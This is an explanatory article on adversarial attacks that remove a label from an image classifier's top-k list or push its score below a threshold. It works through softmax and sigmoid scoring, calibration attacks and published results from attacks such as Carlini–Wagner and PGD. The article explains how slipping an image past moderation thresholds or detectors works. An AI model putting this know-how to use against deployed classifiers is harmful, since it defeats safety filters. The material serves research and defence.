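# Attacks that remove a label from a classifier's top predictions or push its score below a threshold

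## How a classifier's scores become a list of labels

An image classifier takes a picture and outputs one or more labels from a fixed set, such as "dog" or "traffic light". Many classifiers output a list of either the k labels with the highest scores or every label whose score reaches a threshold. An attacker who can alter the picture slightly may want to remove one label, the target label, from that list. The attacker can try to push the label out of the top k (label removal) or lower its score below the threshold (score suppression).

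Both attacks use adversarial examples, which Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) define in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* as slightly perturbed inputs that cause misclassification. The attacker changes the input at prediction time and leaves the trained model unchanged. Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *GSBA^K* that most research on such attacks deals only with the top-ranked label. How hard it is to remove a label from a longer list depends on how the classifier builds the list.

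### From logits to scores

The last layer of a neural-network classifier produces one raw number for each label, called a logit. Logits can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. A higher logit means stronger support for the label.

One photograph in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, has the official label "computer mouse". Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-examined it in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and listed seven more ImageNet classes in the image, including a computer keyboard, a desk and a cellular telephone. Suppose a classifier that has only five labels computes the logits below for this photograph. The numbers are invented.

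| Label | Logit | Softmax score | Sigmoid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| computer mouse | 4.0 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| computer keyboard | 3.5 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| desk | 2.0 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| cellular telephone | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| strawberry | −2.0 | 0.001 | 0.12 |

The softmax function turns the logits z into scores that are all positive and sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For the mouse, exp(4.0) is 54.6 and the five exponentials add up to 96.9, which gives a probability of 0.56. Every label's logit appears in the denominator, so one label's probability can rise only if the total for the others falls by the same amount. This suits a task where each image has exactly one true label.

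The sigmoid function works on each logit separately:

σ(zᵢ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−zᵢ))

Each sigmoid score is a separate yes-or-no judgment about one label, so several scores can be close to one at the same time (those in the table add up to about 3.6). For this reason, designers commonly choose sigmoids for multi-label classifiers, whose inputs can have several true labels.

An attacker can lower a label's softmax score without changing its logit, but can't lower its sigmoid score that way. Suppose a small change to the photograph raises the keyboard's logit from 3.5 to 6.0 and leaves the other four unchanged. The mouse's softmax score drops from 0.56 to 0.12, while its sigmoid score stays at 0.98. The mouse falls from first place to second under both, because softmax and sigmoid each keep the logits in their original order. The ranking is therefore the same in all three columns, but whether a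 label passes a fixed cut-off can depend on which column is used.

Pairing softmax with single-label tasks and sigmoid with multi-label tasks is only a convention. Reza and colleagues, for example, attack multi-label classifiers but assume that the probabilities sum to one. In *Analysis and Optimization of Loss Functions for Multiclass, Top-k, and Multilabel Classification*, Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2016) trained single-label methods on just the most prominent object in each image, then tested how well they recovered all the labels. On the PASCAL VOC dataset, the best of these methods came within little more than 2% of the best method trained on all the labels, measured by mean average precision (a summary of ranking quality across classes). The gap was larger on MS COCO.

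### Three rules for the output, and a mixture

An output rule turns a classifier's scores into the labels it reports. The simplest rule reports only the highest-scoring label, which for the photograph is "computer mouse". A top-k rule sorts the labels by score and reports the first k. With k = 3, the list is mouse, keyboard, desk. A threshold rule reports every label that scores at or above a fixed value t, however many there are. Lapin and colleagues describe the top-k rule as the usual one for single-label classifiers and the threshold rule as the usual one for multi-label classifiers.

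With t = 0.5, the softmax column of the table yields only mouse. Softmax scores sum to one, so at most one of them can exceed 0.5. The sigmoid column yields mouse, keyboard, desk and telephone.

A top-k list always has k entries, even for a picture that resembles nothing in the label set, so a label can leave it only if another label takes its place. A threshold list can be empty. The same label can also be on one list and not the other. In the altered photograph, where the keyboard's logit is 6.0, the mouse's softmax score has fallen far below 0.5, which takes it off the threshold list, but it is still second on the top-3 list.

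Commercial image-labelling services often combine the rules. *DetectLabels*, AWS's reference page for a function of its image-analysis service Rekognition, describes two settings that a customer can use together: a minimum confidence, which is 55% by default, and a maximum number of labels, which is 1,000 by default and can't be set higher. In the page's example, a coastal picture is labelled "lighthouse" at 98.5, "rock" at 79.2 and "sea" at 75.1. The label "sea" would disappear if its confidence fell below 55. If the customer had capped the list at three labels, it would also disappear if another label overtook it, even if its own confidence stayed the same. With the default cap of 1,000, labels are almost always excluded by the threshold rather than the cap.

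These confidences do not have to add up to a fixed total. In Google Cloud's sample response for label detection in its Vision API, a street scene receives "Street" at 0.873, "Snapshot" at 0.852, "Town" at 0.848, "Night" at 0.804 and "Alley" at 0.713, which add up to about 4.1. The service returns at most ten results unless the customer requests a different number. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues found that the length of the list varied between queries and that the scores did not sum to one.

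Commercial services also return labels at several levels of generality. Rekognition returns the ancestors of each label it detects, so a car produces "Car", "Vehicle" and "Transportation". AWS's example of a tulip shows "flower", "plant" and "tulip", each with a score of 99.1. An attacker who removes "tulip" may leave "flower" in the list. Whether that counts as success depends on which labels the customer's software looks for.

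### What depends on a label being in the list

Software that uses such a list often checks only whether a label is there. Someone who searches a photo library for "keyboard" expects to find the desk picture, and it makes no difference to the search that "computer mouse" ranked higher. Microsoft names this use among the intended ones for its Image Analysis service: a photo-sharing app tags its users' pictures automatically, and other users search by tag. Insurance claims processing is another of its examples, one in which the developer would not want to miss any relevant content. Microsoft also describes the moderation of user-uploaded images, where the service scores a picture for adult, racy and gory content and the customer sets the threshold for a flag. A picture whose "gory" score lands just under that threshold passes without a flag. (The current version of the service has an end date: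 according to Microsoft's *Quickstart*, the company will retire Image Analysis 4.0 on September 25, 2028.)

Face matching also uses the threshold rule. The system scores the similarity between two face images and declares a match when the score is high enough.

An attack that only changes the top label may accomplish nothing against a system that shows users several likely labels. Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) made this argument in *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* about search engines, recommendation systems and the cloud services of Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Clarifai. They observed that ordinary attacks sometimes only swap the first and second labels, so users still see the true label.

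### ImageNet, PASCAL VOC and the top-5 habit

Many experiments use two collections of photographs. One is ImageNet, which held 14,197,122 annotated images under 21,841 concepts in August 2014. In this literature, the name usually refers to a smaller part, the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2010. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that each image in the classification task has one official label. They chose the 1,000 classes so that none is a subcategory of another, unlike the layered labels of a commercial service.

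PASCAL VOC, the older benchmark, has only 20 classes, such as person, dog, chair and train, but its annotators marked every object from those classes, an average of 2.7 per image according to Russakovsky and colleagues. This makes it a natural test for multi-label classifiers. With k = 5, a top-k list covers a quarter of PASCAL VOC's labels but only half a percent of ImageNet's.

The ImageNet competition made the five-label list a standard. Entrants could submit five labels per image, and the image counted as correct if any of them matched the official label. The top-5 error is the share of test images on which none did. The organisers originally allowed five labels because labelling every object in more than a million images would have cost too much. A picture with the official label "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a program had no means of determining which fruit to name.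 With five guesses, it could name both without penalty. The organisers at first also computed top-1 error and a measure that penalised confusions between distant classes more than those between close ones. All three measures ranked the competitors in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error.

Later researchers stressed another reason, that many classes are hard to tell apart. Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2015), in *Loss Functions for Top-k Error*, argued that ambiguity between labels grows with the number of classes and calls top-1 error itself into question. *Top-k Multiclass SVM* (2015) concluded that it makes sense to allow k guesses where classes are hard to distinguish. ImageNet has many such cases. Volkov and colleagues show a photograph of a snake officially labeled "Saharan horned viper" that is actually a sidewinder, a species that looks nearly identical to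 a non-expert. They identified it by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Even an expert could not tell some pairs of classes apart, since *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found a handful that are essentially duplicates of each other.

Allowing five guesses can overstate a classifier's quality. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that, on images with several objects, top-5 accuracy was much higher than top-1 accuracy. It was also markedly higher than top-1 accuracy on single-object images, which is about the level expected if the extra guesses helped only when the first guess named another object in the image. Some of the credit therefore probably went to lucky extra guesses.

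The winning top-5 error in the ImageNet competition fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained human's error at about 5%. The organisers then retired the classification task. Researchers now most often report top-1 accuracy for ImageNet.

The official labels are sometimes wrong or incomplete. Volkov and colleagues judge about 12% of those in the validation set (the 50,000 images on which researchers usually test) to be wrong. They find several valid labels on 33.3% of the images and no object from any of the 1,000 classes on 3.8%. When an image has several valid labels, an attacker can therefore push the official one off the list while the remaining entries still describe the picture correctly. Removing a wrong official label may even improve the list.

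### Perturbations, budgets and access

A classifier receives a picture x as a row of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, one for each pixel's red, green and blue values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. An adversarial perturbation v is a second row of the same length that the attacker adds to the first, so the classifier receives x + v. Without a limit on v, the problem would be trivial because the attacker could replace the picture with another one. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget ε and require ‖v‖ ≤ ε, where ‖v‖ is the size of v measured by a norm.

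The two most common norms are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, max |vᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, √(Σ vᵢ²), which adds up changes across all the numbers. Tursynbek and colleagues give an example with an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255, meaning that each colour value may shift by up to 10 of its 255 steps. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by the full 10/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 15.2. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a much smaller ℓ2 norm of 1, but the ℓ∞ norm is also 1, which is about 25 times the budget. A budget is therefore hard to interpret without its norm, and a success rate under one norm does not carry over to the other.

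The attacker's knowledge of the classifier matters as much as the budget. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's structure and parameters and can compute exactly how each score changes with each pixel. With score-based access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the returned scores. With label-only access, the attacker sees only the returned labels.

Real services fall between these definitions. Reza and colleagues assume that a score-based attacker sees the probabilities of all classes, but Google's Vision API gives scores only for the labels it returns. Ilyas and colleagues call this the partial-information setting. Their example of label-only access is Google Photos, which labels a user's pictures without giving any scores. With partial information, an attacker who removes a label from the list can no longer see its score, and so cannot tell whether it fell just below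 the cutoff or far below it.

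## Four attack objectives and how they differ

Whether an attack succeeds depends on what the attacker wants. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that in malware detection, a defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign, and not about harmless programs that set off an alarm. Against a classifier that reports a list of labels, an attacker can have four aims for a target label A, each of which is a condition on the scores of the altered picture.

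| Aim | Condition on the altered picture |
|---|---|
| Confidence reduction | A still has the highest score, but that score is lower than before |
| Top-label attack | A label other than A has the highest score |
| Label removal | A is not among the k highest-scoring labels |
| Score suppression | A's score is below the decision threshold t |

Confidence reduction and the top-label attack make sense only if A starts in first place. Label removal and score suppression apply to any label that is on the list before the attack, including one that starts fourth out of five. With k = 1, label removal and the top-label attack are the same.

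### One label, six outcomes

Suppose a softmax classifier has five labels, A to E, and gives them the scores 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. One operator reports the top two labels and another reports every label that scores at least 0.3, so both report A and B. The table shows six ways an attack could change the scores (all the numbers are invented).

| Scores of A, B, C, D, E | Rank of A | Aims met |
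|---|---|---|
| 0.36, 0.34, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 | confidence reduction |
| 0.34, 0.36, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 2 | top-label attack |
| 0.26, 0.25, 0.20, 0.17, 0.12 | 1 | confidence reduction, score suppression |
| 0.28, 0.40, 0.17, 0.10, 0.05 | 2 | top-label attack, score suppression |
| 0.32, 0.34, 0.33, 0.01, 0.00 | 3 | top-label attack, label removal |
| 0.12, 0.45, 0.28, 0.10, 0.05 | 3 | top-label attack, label removal, score suppression |

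No other combination is possible for a label that starts in first place. Confidence reduction can't occur together with a top-label attack, and the label can't leave the top two without losing first place.

When A scores 0.34 and B scores 0.36, an ordinary adversarial attack has succeeded because B outranks A. Neither operator's list has lost a label, since A and B are both in the top two and above the 0.3 threshold. When A instead scores 0.26 and is still the classifier's best guess, the top-two list is still A and B, but the threshold list is empty because no label reaches 0.3.

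The opposite happens when A scores 0.32. B and C now both score higher, so A is not in the top-two list. The threshold list still contains A and has grown from two labels to three.

A top-label attack can succeed without lowering A's score. If the scores changed to 0.44, 0.50, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, A would lose first place to B even though its score had risen from 0.40 to 0.44.

### When removal implies suppression

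If the threshold were 0.35 instead of 0.3, the case in which A scores 0.32 would also count as score suppression. This follows from the general limit that a softmax label outside the top k scores at most 1/(k+1).

If label A is outside the top k, its softmax score p is at most 1/(k+1). At least k other labels have scores of p or higher, so their scores and A's add up to at least (k+1)p. Softmax scores sum to one, so (k+1)p ≤ 1.

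Label removal therefore guarantees score suppression whenever t is greater than 1/(k+1). This limit is 1/2 for k = 1, 1/3 for k = 2, 1/6 for k = 5 and 1/11 for k = 10. In the example, k is 2 and the threshold of 0.3 is slightly below 1/3, so there is a narrow range of scores, between 0.3 and 1/3, in which A can be outside the top two and still pass the threshold.

No smaller limit would work, because a label outside the top k can score just under 1/(k+1). This happens when k+1 labels share almost all of the total score equally.

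An attacker can use the same limit to work out how far a score has to fall. A label with a softmax score of 0.95 can't leave a top-five list until its score falls to 1/6 or less. If an operator uses softmax scores and a threshold above 0.5, every successful top-label attack also removes the label from the threshold list.

Pushing a label's score below a threshold does not necessarily remove it from the top predictions. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 labels gives B a score of 0.999 and A a score of 0.0009, and the other 998 labels share the remaining 0.0001. A is far below any threshold an operator is likely to choose, but it still ranks second. This requires B's logit to be only about 7 higher than A's. Raising B's logit further would push A's score closer to zero and leave A in second place.

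The highest of C softmax scores is at least 1/C, because the scores add up to one. Lower ranks have no such minimum. A label that scores below 0.001 in a 1,000-label classifier therefore can't be first, but it may still be second.

Sigmoid scores have no fixed total, so an attack can remove a label from the top predictions without pushing its score below a threshold, or do the reverse. The cellular telephone in the desk photograph, for example, is missing from the top-three list but passes a threshold of 0.5. If all five scores were low, a label could be below the threshold and still be in the top three. The same is true of face-similarity scores and of the confidences that Rekognition and Google's Vision API return.

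### Rescaling scores without changing ranks

An operator can also move a score across the threshold without any attack. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Operators use temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a positive number T before the softmax, to bring a trained classifier's scores closer to its actual accuracy. With T = 1, the formula is the ordinary softmax. The scores become more equal as T increases, but the logits stay in the same order, so every top-k list stays the same.

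Changing the temperature T can change which labels are on a threshold list. With T = 3, the original scores in the example become 0.27, 0.24, 0.19, 0.17 and 0.13, so A drops below the threshold of 0.3 even though the picture is unaltered. With T = 0.5, A's score in the altered picture where it had 0.26 rises to 0.32, which puts A back on the list. An attack could therefore count as successful score suppression at one temperature and as a failure at another.

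For sigmoid scores, an operator could cancel the effect of the temperature T by moving the threshold. For softmax scores, one new threshold may not be enough, because changing T can reverse which of two pictures has the higher score for a label. Suppose that at T = 1, label A scores 0.40 in one picture, where B scores 0.57 and the other three labels score 0.01 each. In a second picture, A scores 0.42 and the other four labels score 0.145 each. At T = 3, A scores 0.33 in the first picture and 0.26 in the second. A study of score suppression therefore has to state both the threshold and how it computed the scores, whereas a study of label removal needs to state only k.

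### Confidence reduction, from a named goal to a tested attack

Researchers named confidence reduction as a goal well before they studied it closely. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, listed four goals in order of increasing difficulty:

1. lower the classifier's confidence, which makes the class ambiguous;
2. change the output to any other class;
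3. produce some input, such as a set of meaningless speckles, that the classifier puts in a chosen class;
4. make the classifier put a specific existing input in a chosen class.

They built an attack for the hardest of these goals. It made the classifier label images of handwritten digits as any other digit the attacker chose. It succeeded 97.10% of the time and changed 4.02% of the input values on average.

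Later surveys, including *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), repeated the list. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) observed that researchers studying adversarial examples had not explored confidence reduction. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) nevertheless included it in a draft report, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019). The report lists it first among "integrity violations", the attacks that undermine a model's predictions. Its glossary gives the example of a stop sign that a classifier still recognises, but with lower confidence.

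NIST withdrew the draft in March 2023 and replaced it with a new taxonomy. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), has no entry for confidence reduction in its index of attacks or glossary. It describes evasion, the main kind of attack at prediction time, as changing an input's class. Its definition of an integrity violation is wider, covering any interference that makes a system produce the predictions an attacker wants. That definition could include label removal and score suppression, although the index names neither.

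Vassilev and colleagues also describe an early attack similar to score suppression. In 2013, Biggio and co-authors minimized the single output score of classifiers that distinguish malicious from benign inputs. With two softmax labels and a threshold of 0.5, pushing "malicious" below the threshold and making "benign" the top label are equivalent. The two aims differ if the operator picks a different threshold or adds a third label.

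The older definitions of confidence reduction don't require the top label to stay the same. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) states explicitly that lower confidence is enough, whether or not the prediction changes. Like Papernot and colleagues, it treats confidence reduction as the easiest goal.

For images, lowering the classifier's confidence in a label can be easier than changing the top label. Suppose label A starts with a softmax score above 0.5 and an attacker has found a perturbation that changes the top label. If the attacker adds the perturbation gradually, the scores change smoothly, so A is tied with another label at the moment it loses first place, and its score is at most 0.5. By stopping just before the tie, the attacker lowers A's score to about 0.5 or less with a smaller perturbation and leaves the top label unchanged. This argument doesn't cover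 an attacker who needs A's score to fall much further, for example below 0.1, which can be harder than changing the top label.

### Calibration attacks

The attacks in *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) must leave every predicted label unchanged, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. The attacks change the confidence so that it no longer matches the accuracy.

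Their underconfidence attack lowers the gap between the top label's score and the next highest score:

loss = p_top − max p_other

The black-box version repeatedly adds a small change to the picture, submits the result to the classifier, and keeps the change only if the loss has fallen and the top label is the same. It stops when the loss is below 0.01 or when it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

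Obadinma and colleagues tested the attack on two kinds of image classifier, a convolutional network (ResNet) and a vision transformer (ViT). The datasets were CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The table gives the average confidence in the predicted label before and after the attack.

| Dataset | ResNet, before | ResNet, after | ViT, before | ViT, after |
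|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.916 | 0.465 | 0.882 | 0.404 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.936 | 0.605 | 0.825 | 0.536 |
| GTSRB | 0.980 | 0.591 | 0.922 | 0.498 |

For ResNet, the median attack took about 43 queries on CIFAR-100, 103 on the traffic signs and 260 on Caltech-101. Lowering confidence also took fewer queries than raising it. When ResNet's confidence in a CIFAR-100 prediction was near 90%, the attack needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower it by ten percentage points and 36.5 to raise it by ten. For ViT, the averages were 20 and 884.

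An operator who accepts a traffic sign only at a confidence of 0.9 or more would reject many signs under this attack, even though the classifier still labels them correctly. The averages don't show what share of pictures fell below any particular threshold.

Methods that detect ordinary adversarial examples often did worse against these attacks. On CIFAR-100, a detector called SpectralDefense was 98.0% accurate at telling clean pictures from ones altered by an ordinary black-box attack, but 65.5% accurate against the underconfidence version of the same attack. Guessing would give about 50%. The drop was much smaller in some other tests, such as white-box attacks on the traffic signs, where accuracy fell from 98.5% to 93.0%.

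The underconfidence loss works poorly for score suppression because it measures the gap between two scores, not how high the top score is. In the five-label example, the loss is 0.02 when A scores 0.36 and B scores 0.34, and 0.01 when A scores 0.26 and B scores 0.25. These losses are nearly the same, but A is above the threshold of 0.3 only in the first case. If two labels tied at 0.5, the loss would be zero, leaving nothing to minimize even though both scores would be above the threshold.

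*The Confidence Trap* (2026) criticises the loss on similar grounds. The lowest confidence a top label can have is 1/C, and successful underconfidence attacks usually stopped far above it. The paper tested the attack on graph neural networks that label the nodes of a network, altering the links between nodes. Many attacks ended without changing any links, mostly on predictions with a confidence of about 0.55. The paper attributes this partly to the rule that the label must stay the same. Links can only be present or absent, so an attacker can't always stop just before the label changes, as an attacker altering a picture can. An attacker who only wants score suppression can let the top label change.

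Obadinma and colleagues also combined the two directions in a "maximum miscalibration" attack, which lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises that of wrong ones. They measured the damage by the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For a classifier with accuracy q and C classes, this error is at most 1 − q/C, which it reaches when every wrong prediction has a confidence of 1 and every correct one has a confidence of 1/C. For the ResNet on CIFAR-100, the limit is about 0.99, and the attack raised the error from 0.052 to 0.606.

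To choose this attack's direction for each picture, the attacker has to know whether the classifier's prediction is correct. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) shows that an attacker can do without this knowledge. In its tests on models that answer questions about images, the attack used the model's original confidence as a stand-in for correctness, lowering high confidences and raising low ones. After the attack, the chance that a correct answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one was between 0.262 and 0.461 for the two methods of reading out confidence tested this way, compared with 0.5 for random confidences.

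*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studied attacks on language models that state their confidence in words or numbers. It separately examined the cases in which the answer stayed the same, which an ordinary evaluation would count as failed attacks. The stated confidence was more likely to fall sharply when the answer changed.

An operator can try to counter score suppression by raising the scores again. Obadinma and colleagues proposed compression scaling for this, assuming that a good classifier is usually both accurate and confident. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and picks a temperature that moves each prediction into a higher and narrower range. This can lift a suppressed label's score back over the threshold, but it can't return a removed label to a top-k list, because each picture's labels keep their order. It also raises low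 scores that no attacker caused, such as those for blurred or ambiguous pictures.

### Longer lists

A top-five list contains the top-three list, which contains the top label. An attack that removes a label from the top five therefore also removes it from every shorter list. The reverse doesn't hold, since a label that loses first place may still be second.

This relies on a fixed rule for ties. In *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning*, Hu, Wang and Lyu (2022) write s_[k] for the k-th largest value in a set. They assume no two values are equal, because any consistent rule can break ties. In this notation, A is off the list when its score is below p_[k], the k-th largest score.

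The smallest perturbation that removes a label from the top k predictions never shrinks as k grows. At a fixed perturbation budget, the best possible attack can't succeed more often against a top-five list than against a top-three list. A real attack may be weaker than the best possible one, so its measured success rates can break this pattern if a researcher runs a separate search for each k.

Similarly, a score below 0.3 is also below every higher threshold, so score suppression is harder with a lower threshold.

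### Removing one true label or all of them

A picture with several true labels raises a further question: how many of them have to disappear? Suppose a picture shows a person and a dog, and the classifier's top-two list is "person, dog". If the list becomes "person, cow", the attack has removed one true label. If it becomes "cow, horse", the attack has removed both. With Y as the set of true labels, the two conditions are:

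- any true label removed: the lowest score in Y is below p_[k];
- all true labels removed: the highest score in Y is below p_[k].

An attack that removes all the labels also counts as a success under "any", so on the same attacked pictures the success rate for "any" is at least as high as the rate for "all". Neither rate directly measures how often an attack hides the person. An attacker with that goal fails if the list becomes "person, cow", which counts as a success under "any", and succeeds if it becomes "dog, cow", which counts as a failure under "all".

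The "any" condition is also meaningless when a picture has more true labels than the list has places. The desk photograph has eight valid ImageNet labels, so a top-five list leaves out at least three of them even without an attack. The same choice between "any" and "all" arises for score suppression, with the threshold t in place of p_[k].

Reza and colleagues use both conditions in the description of their attack on top-k lists. Their formula for success in an untargeted attack, one that doesn't prescribe the new labels, is that the set of true labels is not a subset of the top-k list. Taken literally, this means "any": the set stops being a subset as soon as one true label is missing. (The subset sign has to allow for equal sets. Otherwise an unaltered picture whose top-k list is exactly its set of true labels would already count as a success.)

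The quantity that guides their search corresponds to "all". It is the k-th highest score among the wrong labels minus the highest score among the true labels, so it is positive only if k wrong labels score higher than every true label. Suppose k is 2 and the scores for the picture of the person and the dog are now person 0.40, cow 0.30, dog 0.20 and horse 0.10. The top two labels are person and cow, so the dog is missing and the written success condition is met. But the second-highest wrong label is horse at 0.10 and the highest true label is person at 0.40, so the difference is −0.30, which the search treats as a failure.

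Reza and colleagues almost certainly meant that all the true labels must leave the top k. They describe the aim as moving the set of true labels outside the top k, and they say that a successful picture's top k labels can be any labels except the true ones. Their search also fits this reading. It first looks for the boundary between failure and success, then uses the difference in scores to find a smaller perturbation along that boundary. The difference is zero when the last true label leaves the top k, but it can still be far below zero when only the first has left, which makes it a poor guide to the boundary in that case. To match the search, the success condition should require that no true label is in the top k.

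The mismatch doesn't affect the paper's main results. The untargeted tests used ImageNet pictures with one official label each, so "any" and "all" are equivalent. The tests on pictures with several true labels were replacement attacks, which succeed only if the list contains only chosen wrong labels. But a researcher who used the written condition for an untargeted test on PASCAL VOC pictures would count "person, cow" as a success and could report a higher success rate than under the intended condition.

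## Where the true label lands when an attack aims at other labels

An attack meant only to change the top label may leave the true label in second place or push it out of the top five. In *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation*, Zhang and Wu (2020) measured which happens. They attacked ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2016, with white-box access. They used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, two from each of 500 classes, that the network labelled correctly before the attack.

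Zhang and Wu compared four methods. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2016, searches for the smallest perturbation that makes a chosen wrong label the top prediction. Zhang and Wu ran it once with a short search and once with a long one. The other three methods try to lower the true label's score without choosing a label to replace it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single large step, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes ten smaller ones, and MI-FGSM takes ten steps that each keep part of the previous direction.

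| Result | Carlini–Wagner, short search | Carlini–Wagner, long search | FGSM | PGD | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top label changed | 99.9% | 100% | 80.7% | 100% | 99.9% |
| True label still in top 3 | 36.9% | 71.9% | 25.5% | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| True label still in top 5 | 50.5% | 87.0% | 37.8% | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| True label still in top 10 | 66.3% | 96.1% | 52.8% | 12% | 6.0% |
| True label still in top 50 | 90.0% | 99.9% | 81.2% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
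| True label still in top 100 | 95.1% | 100% | 89.2% | 43.9% | 32.3% |
| Average rank of true label | 20.4 | 2.6 | 44.2 | 306.5 | 404.4 |

With the long search, the Carlini–Wagner attack changed the top label of every photograph, but the true label stayed in the top five for 87.0% of them. As a label removal attack with k = 5, it would have a success rate of 13.0%, compared with 98.1% for MI-FGSM.

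The table's average rank of 2.6 fits the shares above it only if Zhang and Wu counted first place as rank 0. If first place is rank 1, those shares give an average of at least 3.0, so the average on that scale is probably 3.6. The shares for FGSM probably cover only the photographs on which it succeeded. If they also covered its failures, where the true label stays first, only 6.2% of the true labels would be second or third and 12.3% would be fourth or fifth, which would be odd.

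### Why the Carlini–Wagner attack leaves the true label near the top

The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a weighted loss. For a chosen label t, the loss is

loss = max(0, max_{c≠t} z_c − z_t)

where z_c is the logit of label c. The loss is positive while some other label outranks t, and zero from the moment t is first. Take the desk photograph, where the computer mouse has a logit of 4.0 and the strawberry −2.0. If a perturbation raises the strawberry to 4.1 and leaves the other logits alone, the loss is zero and the mouse is second. Pushing the mouse further down would bring the attacker no gain. Only the size of the perturbation still counts, and shrinking it moves the picture back towards the original, in which the mouse was first.

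A longer search makes the attack worse at removing the true label from the top five. The short search tries nine loss weights with 30 steps each, and the long search takes 1,000 steps per weight. In Zhang and Wu's tests with randomly chosen target labels, the long search cut the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation from 1.27 to 0.52, but it raised the share of true labels that stayed in the top five from about half to 87.0%.

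FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM instead increase the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the softmax score of the true label. The cross-entropy keeps growing as p approaches zero, so the attacker can still increase it by lowering p after the true label has lost first place. Zhang and Wu (2019) noted this difference between the objectives in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, an earlier version of the work.

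But the methods also differ in how much they change the picture. With random targets, the average ℓ2 size of the perturbations was 14.2 for PGD and 17.6 for MI-FGSM, about 27 and 34 times the size for the long Carlini–Wagner search. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the larger perturbation.

### Interest class rank

*Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) makes a cleaner comparison by changing only the loss and keeping the budget and the number of steps fixed. It introduces a measure called the interest class rank, which, for an attack that prescribes no new label, is the rank of the true label after the attack. A label at rank 20 is off a top-10 list but still on a top-30 list, so this one number per picture shows, for every k, whether the attack removed the label from the top k.

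The true label's average rank over many pictures does not show how often an attack removes it from the top k. If the true label is second in 90 pictures and 982nd in ten, its average rank is 100, but the attack has removed it from the top five in only 10% of cases. Zhang and Wu's results have a similar spread. After PGD, the true label's average rank was 306.5, but 43.9% of the true labels were still in the top 100. A study of label removal should therefore report success rates at particular values of k as well as the average rank.

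Papers on defences sometimes report top-5 accuracy under attack, the share of pictures whose true label stays in the top five. *QUEST* (2026), which proposes a new attention mechanism for vision transformers, reports both top-1 and top-5 accuracy under FGSM, PGD and two other attacks. Researchers built these attacks to change the top label, so an attacker who tries to remove the true label from the top five could push top-5 accuracy lower.

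### Speed against distance

Zhang and colleagues argue that the usual losses favour changing the top label quickly over moving the true label far down. They compare the losses by their gradients, which show how an attacker who could set the logits directly would move each one. Their example has a true label, A, and two other labels, B and C. The logits are 1, 0.2 and −1.2, and the softmax scores are 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07.

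- **Margin loss:** the gradient is (−1, 1, 0). This is the Carlini–Wagner idea without a chosen target: lower A and raise whichever other label is highest.
- **Cross-entropy:** the gradient is (−0.36, 0.29, 0.07). It lowers A and raises the others in proportion to their scores, so most of the gain goes to B.
- **Relative cross-entropy:** the gradient is (−0.67, 0.33, 0.33). It lowers A and raises B and C equally.

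The first two losses push the input toward the nearest boundary, which is between A and B. This changes the top label quickly, but C's logit rises little or not at all, so C gains less on A than B does.

Relative cross-entropy is the loss that Zhang and colleagues propose. (They also call it normalised cross-entropy.) It subtracts the average cross-entropy over all C labels from the cross-entropy of the true label y:

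loss = CE(y) − (1/C) Σ_c CE(c)

Each cross-entropy is a label's negative logit plus a term that is the same for all labels. This term cancels in the loss, leaving the average logit minus the true label's logit. In the networks that Zhang and colleagues examined, the logits of a picture add up to almost exactly zero, so raising the loss means lowering the true label's logit. The attack's direction never depends on which other label is currently closest, and they found that this made the attack slower in the very first steps.

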